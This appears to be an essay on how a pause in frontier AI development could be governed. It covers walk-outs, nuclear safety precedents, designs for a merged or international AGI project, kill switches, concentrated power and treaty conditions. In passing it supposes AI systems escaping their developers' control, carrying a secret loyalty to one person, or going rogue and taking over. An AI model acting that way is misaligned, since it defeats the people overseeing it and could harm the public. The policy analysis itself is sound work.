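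A walk-out by researchers has serious practical problems. Researchers could lose their jobs, and those on American H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Staff in China might face worse. The organisers would also have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers. Even a successful walk-out may have less effect each year, because AI systems already do a growing share of the research. A company could keep many experiments going with the staff who stayed, at least for a few months.

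### Whether structure explains the differences

Biology, nuclear weapons and AI differ in much more than who is in charge, so the cases cannot be compared cleanly. Organisations whose culture changed while their structure stayed the same are more informative. One is the CDC, where news of accidents travelled much faster in December 2014 than it had that May. Another is the Department of Energy, whose new secretary, James Watkins, announced three weeks after the Rocky Flats raid that at least 51% of contractors' bonuses would depend on safety, health and the environment. This change did not require him to reorganise the weapons complex.

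OpenAI also became willing to stop some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, although its investors and rivals were the same as before. Altman called the attack the first security breach that he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

Whether managers listen therefore seems to depend more on recent accidents, and on leaders who respond to them, than on structure. This is a problem for anyone designing a pause, because the effect of an accident may not last. For example, Los Alamos shut down nearly everything in 2004, but seven years later its technicians unsafely lined up plutonium rods for a photograph.

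How a project is organised has a clearer effect when managers do not listen to staff concerns. Coxon could leave and warn the public, but someone at a secret state project may have no lawful way to do so. Outsiders then have to find the problem themselves, which at Rocky Flats required a search warrant.

However, competition alone does not give outsiders much power. The political scientist Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that monitors without government backing end up serving the industry, because they depend on the companies for access and may hope to work for them. He points out that bank supervisors can do their job because the law requires banks to admit them. The nuclear safety board has a similar legal right of access, which a company's invited evaluators lack, even though it works inside one of the most secretive organisations in the United States.

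A state project with a strong outside board, a second laboratory to check its results and a protected route to the legislature could therefore have a better safety culture than a private company with none of these. But governments have usually added such safeguards late. The American weapons complex was more than 40 years old when Congress created its safety board.

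## Merging frontier research into one project

A government that merged its country's frontier projects could write safeguards such as an outside board into the founding law. Many advocates of merging also hope that a single project could pause when several rivals would all feel they had to keep going.

### Four designs

| Design | Members | Votes | What outsiders may not do | Who can order a halt |
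|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One state | None outside its government | Frontier training in that country | The head of government, the director, and a board if the legislature creates one |
| Multinational laboratory | As many states as will join | One per state, if it follows CERN | Training above a compute limit, anywhere | A majority of members |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Nine founding states led by the US, plus later investors | 52% for the US, 15% for the other founders, up to 33% for everyone else | Training above 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval | The US, and perhaps any founder with a kill switch |
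| Largest runs only | One state or several | As the members agree | The largest or most dangerous training runs | The project for its own runs, each company for the rest |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes an American national project but takes no position on whether to create one. The president might start it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts, though whether this would work without Congress or the courts is contested. Leaders or technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to show it was safe to continue before each new stage. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model.

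*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a laboratory that would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally train a model using more than a set amount of compute. CERN, where each member state has one vote, has no such monopoly on particle physics. *Taking control* (2023) also supports such a laboratory and proposes that it concentrate on how to control very advanced AI.

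The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a smaller group. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Half its data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding states. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block a decision.

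The major decisions listed in the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* include which company to hire, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but not when to start or stop a training run. Since the other members together hold at most 48% of the votes, they could not outvote the United States to order a halt. Their best chance to secure one would be when the project adopts its scaling policy, which also needs two thirds of the votes and could set the conditions in advance that would force a stop. MacAskill also wants the leaders of every founding state to have access to kill switches for the data centres, but concedes that the United States might not accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

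MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, but for some of them this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The initial agreements were temporary, and their replacement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

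Intelsat is good evidence that allies will join a project they cannot control and can agree on one in about two years. But it is poor evidence about whether they would agree to pause, because Intelsat's members wanted more satellites. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival system that remained small, whereas a Chinese AI project outside the group would be a serious competitor.

The most limited design centralises only the largest training runs. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that carries out only the first, longest stage of training and tests the result for safety. Several companies would then refine the models and sell access to them. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* would limit the monopoly to large runs meant to automate AI research or produce other potentially catastrophic abilities.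 Companies could still build powerful systems for forecasting or policy analysis, which would make the plan easier for them to accept. But outsiders might be able to turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with further training. A halt at the central project would also not stop the companies' own reinforcement learning, which was the stage OpenAI chose to pause in August 2026.

### Whether a project without rivals would stop

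If companies keep going mainly because they fear stopping alone, the managers of a single project with no rival should find it easy to stop. They would lose little, so they would stop when the danger was great enough.

A national project would still have foreign rivals. MacAskill would encourage China to invest in his proposed project but would not make it a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Only a worldwide monopoly would remove every rival, and its members would have to find hidden clusters, inspect data centres and punish violators in every country. States that could do this could also enforce a pause without building a shared laboratory.

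The laboratory could still make such a ban easier to accept, because states that gave up their own projects would get a share in one that continued. MacAskill extends this to countries outside the project. Those that stopped frontier training would receive cheap access to the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. These profits depend on the project continuing to develop AI, so a simple pause would have no comparable profits to share.

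Rivalry is probably not the only reason developers hurry, because a project's owners may want speed for their own reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A project founded on either basis would probably treat a halt as a failure.

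Even MacAskill's project would speed up research at first. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to gain a decisive lead that it could later use to go slowly. MacAskill accepts that AGI would arrive earlier, but thinks the ability to stop and start is worth it. If research compute grew by the same factor, and speed depended on its square root, as in Gan's model, a project with three times the compute would have to stop for about five months in every twelve just to keep its average speed unchanged. With ten times the compute, it would have to stop for about eight.

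The Manhattan Project continued after Germany, its main rival, surrendered in May 1945, and it tested its first bomb two months later. The United States was still at war with Japan, so its government had another use for the weapon. The owners of a powerful AI system would also have many uses for it besides competing with a rival.

### When the head of government refuses

Suppose 200 scientists at a country's only frontier project warn that the next model may escape their control and ask for a six-month halt. The director agrees. The head of government refuses because intelligence reports put a foreign project four months behind.

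| Who else could act | Single state project | National champion | Competing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own chief | Can delay until the head of government appoints someone else | Can stop, but the state will press for a restart | Each can stop one company without asking the government |
| Legislature | Can cut funds or pass a law, if its members hear of the request | Can pass a law or withdraw state support | Can pass a law covering every company |
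| Courts | Secrecy makes a lawsuit difficult | Can hear some shareholders' and contract claims | Can hear claims from shareholders, customers and local governments |
| Staff | Can resign, but may not be free to explain why | Can resign, with few similar jobs at home | Can resign, speak publicly or join a rival |
| Suppliers and investors | Have little influence if the state takes the chips it needs | Can withhold money or chips, unless the state replaces them | Can withhold money or chips from a company |
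| Other governments | Can only bargain or threaten, unless they hold kill switches | Can restrict its sales in their markets | Can restrict sales in their markets |

A legislature would probably be too slow to impose a pause. It might take months to pass a law, and it would first have to know about the danger. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project while it was under way. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could act faster by refusing to approve the next training run, but it would help only if the head of government could not replace its members at will.

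With competing companies, the head of government's refusal would matter less, but all the leading companies would have to agree to stop. Let *h* be the chance that the head of government supports a halt, and *q* the chance that all the companies agree to one by themselves. A single state project stops with probability *h*. Separate companies stop with probability *q* if the government has no power to halt them, and with probability

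1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*)

if it does. With *h* at 30% and *q* at 10%, a merger would triple the chance of a halt in a country without such a law, from 10% to 30%. But a law allowing the government to stop separate companies would raise it to 37%, because the companies could still stop when the government refused. These numbers are invented, and a head of government who wanted speed might press the companies to keep going. Even so, most of the benefit comes from the power to order a halt, which a legislature could grant without merging anyone.

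The scientists might also be wrong, in which case the refusal would save six months of useful work. This makes it risky to give many parties a kill switch. If nine founding states each had a 5% chance of using theirs without good reason in a given year, the chance of a needless halt that year would be 37%. Bostrom mentions a mechanism that disables chips only when a set number of parties agree. If any three of the nine had to agree, the chance of a needless halt would fall below 1%. If the danger were real and each state had a 50% chance of recognising it, three or more would still act 91% of the time. These figures assume that the states decide independently, which is optimistic for close allies that share intelligence and depend on American protection.

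### The danger of concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson object to a single Western project mainly because it would have too much power. Their best guess is that this would make centralising bad overall, though they call the question very uncertain and say that no one should be confident that centralising would be good.

A merger would remove the competitors who have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. This would make it easier to train an AI system with a secret loyalty to one person, because few outsiders would know how to look for it. The project would also face no commercial pressure to sell its best models, so its staff and the government could keep those models' abilities to themselves. It would work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. Hadshar and Davidson fear that, in the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent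 control of the country.

A pause could make this problem worse. If the law bans frontier training everywhere else, a project that stops training keeps the only frontier model, and no one else can legally catch up. Its staff could keep using that model for surveillance, cyberattacks or political advice throughout the pause, unless the agreement restricted the model's use as well as training.

The objection deserves less weight if the other dangers are greater. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance that misaligned AI takes over below 10%, and acknowledge that many people put it higher. Someone who put it at 50%, and thought a merged project would really stop, could reasonably accept more political risk.

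### Replies to the objection

Defenders of a single project can answer that a law could forbid it to lobby, advertise or invest in the media, and require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson consider such checks weaker than competition, because a government can repeal a law, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses its customers. They have seen no plan that would clearly prevent a very powerful project from ignoring its restrictions.

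MacAskill proposes dividing control between governments. The project would encrypt its weights and give each founding state a share of the decryption key, so that two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use a complete copy. If engineers could make this work while the model was serving customers, it would be a real obstacle to one country seizing the project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds fixed voting shares, so that no country could gain votes by creating a large population of digital citizens, and a date by which members must renegotiate the arrangement. Dividing control protects against a coup better than it ensures a halt, because the same voting rules leave ordinary decisions to the United States.

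Another reply is that power will concentrate even if nobody plans a merger. Training may become too expensive for more than one developer, the first company to automate its own research may leave the others behind, or a worried government may take over. Forethought expects that if a private company were about to gain overwhelming power, a government would step in and hastily set up a state project without allies. On this view, it is better to design a good project early.

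Hadshar and Davidson agree that an early design would be better if centralisation were certain, but they doubt that it is. On cost, *n* projects can share a market if

*R* > *nC*,

where *R* is the total revenue and *C* is the cost of each project. Two can survive if revenue is more than twice the cost of one, and five if it is more than five times. To stop one company from pulling too far ahead, a government could make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute behind its best one. That would limit the leader's power, but it would also shorten everyone's breakout time and make a later pause harder to keep. Governments can also involve themselves through contracts and partnerships without owning the work.

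Bostrom proposes spreading ownership instead. AGI companies would stay private, sell shares worldwide (including to foreign governments), and put some of their data centres abroad. The host government could still forbid more advanced training until a company met safety standards, and other governments could seize the data centres on their territory if the host broke its promises. This would keep several independent ways to stop the work. However, most shareholders would have a financial interest in the companies' growth.

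MacAskill has become more doubtful about an international project since he first proposed one, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

### A shared project as a way to end a pause

A merger could also come at the end of a pause. According to Finke, the draft treaty on superintelligence includes a cautious, globally monitored project among the conditions for ending its restrictions. He compares this with other possible conditions, grading each by how accurately it would show that development had become safe and how easily the parties could tell that it had been met.

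| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to resume at full speed |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could cause an incident to prolong the limits |
| Better safety research and social resilience | High | Medium | Governments and experts may disagree about what is enough |
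| A shared global project | Medium | High | It needs a possibly unprecedented level of cooperation |

Everyone could see whether the shared project existed, but its existence would not make AI safe. Its managers would still have to decide when to train the next model, though without pressure from competitors. Finke also points out that if the agreement kept the limits in force until a particular state joined, that state could prolong them by staying out. China or the United States could use this to demand more votes.

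Finke's own recommendation does not depend on a shared project. The limits would last five years, followed by conditions that a new organisation proposes. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the limits for two years or end the agreement. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If an extension needs everybody's consent, a state that wanted to resume could refuse every condition and wait for the agreement to end. Finke suggests removing this veto by letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the conditions.

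### One month, then a convention

MacAskill has also proposed a much shorter pause that would need no merger. Under this plan, published by Forethought, the United States would commit in advance to stopping frontier development for one month when AI reached an agreed threshold marking the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. A panel of experts would use technical tests and economic data to decide when AI had reached the threshold.

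During that month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties. Any country that also verifiably paused and did not steal model weights could send delegates. They would discuss limits on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds and how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably have the final say.

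A one-month pause would reduce the leader's advantage only slightly. If American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as Finke assumes, a pause that China did not join would use up about a seventh of the lead. The pause would also come when governments could see the danger most clearly and had better AI systems to advise them. The delegates could extend it if they needed more time.

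The delegates would almost certainly need more time. The founders of Intelsat took two years to agree on satellites, and a pause on H5N1 research that was meant to last 60 days lasted a year. MacAskill replies that planning a convention would encourage people to draft treaties beforehand, as often happens with a new constitution. If drafts were ready, a month might be enough to settle the remaining disputes. Otherwise the delegates would probably produce a statement of principles and request an extension, which the United States could refuse.

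The plan also depends on an American president keeping an earlier president's promise when breaking it would be most tempting. MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to continue unless the government kept to the plan. Forethought's own summary, in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), says it is unclear whether enforcement would work. A reader of the proposal objected that the panel might declare an explosion when none was happening, or that governments might neglect gradual dangers while waiting for one.

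### Before the merger takes effect

The order of events matters because a merger takes time. Belfield's plan for an allied project starts with a pilot, increases investment as the pilot produces results, then brings in the remaining projects, and only then seeks agreements with adversaries. Starting small would reveal mistakes while they are easier to fix. But China would watch the allied project grow through several phases before receiving an offer, and would have strong reason to build its own. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which the United States and China each merge their companies into a national project, and only agree to limit training after a rogue AI system has killed hundreds of people.

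Companies might rush to build better models once a government announced a merger, because each company's price would depend partly on its best model and its researchers would want the strongest claim to lead the new project. The United States similarly rushed through nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium.

If the merger takes effect 18 months after it is announced, the companies might respond by raising the share of their compute used for capability research from 50% to 78%. In Gan's model, they would then advance 25% faster and make 22.5 months of normal progress in those 18 months. The merged project would have to stop for four and a half months just to offset the speed-up caused by the announcement. It would be less willing to stop if Chinese developers had sped up too.

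A government could weaken this incentive by basing the price of each company on its value before the announcement. It could also limit the size of training runs from the announcement until the merger was complete. This limit would prevent most of the rush, but it would require the same legal powers, inspectors and foreign cooperation as a pause among separate companies.
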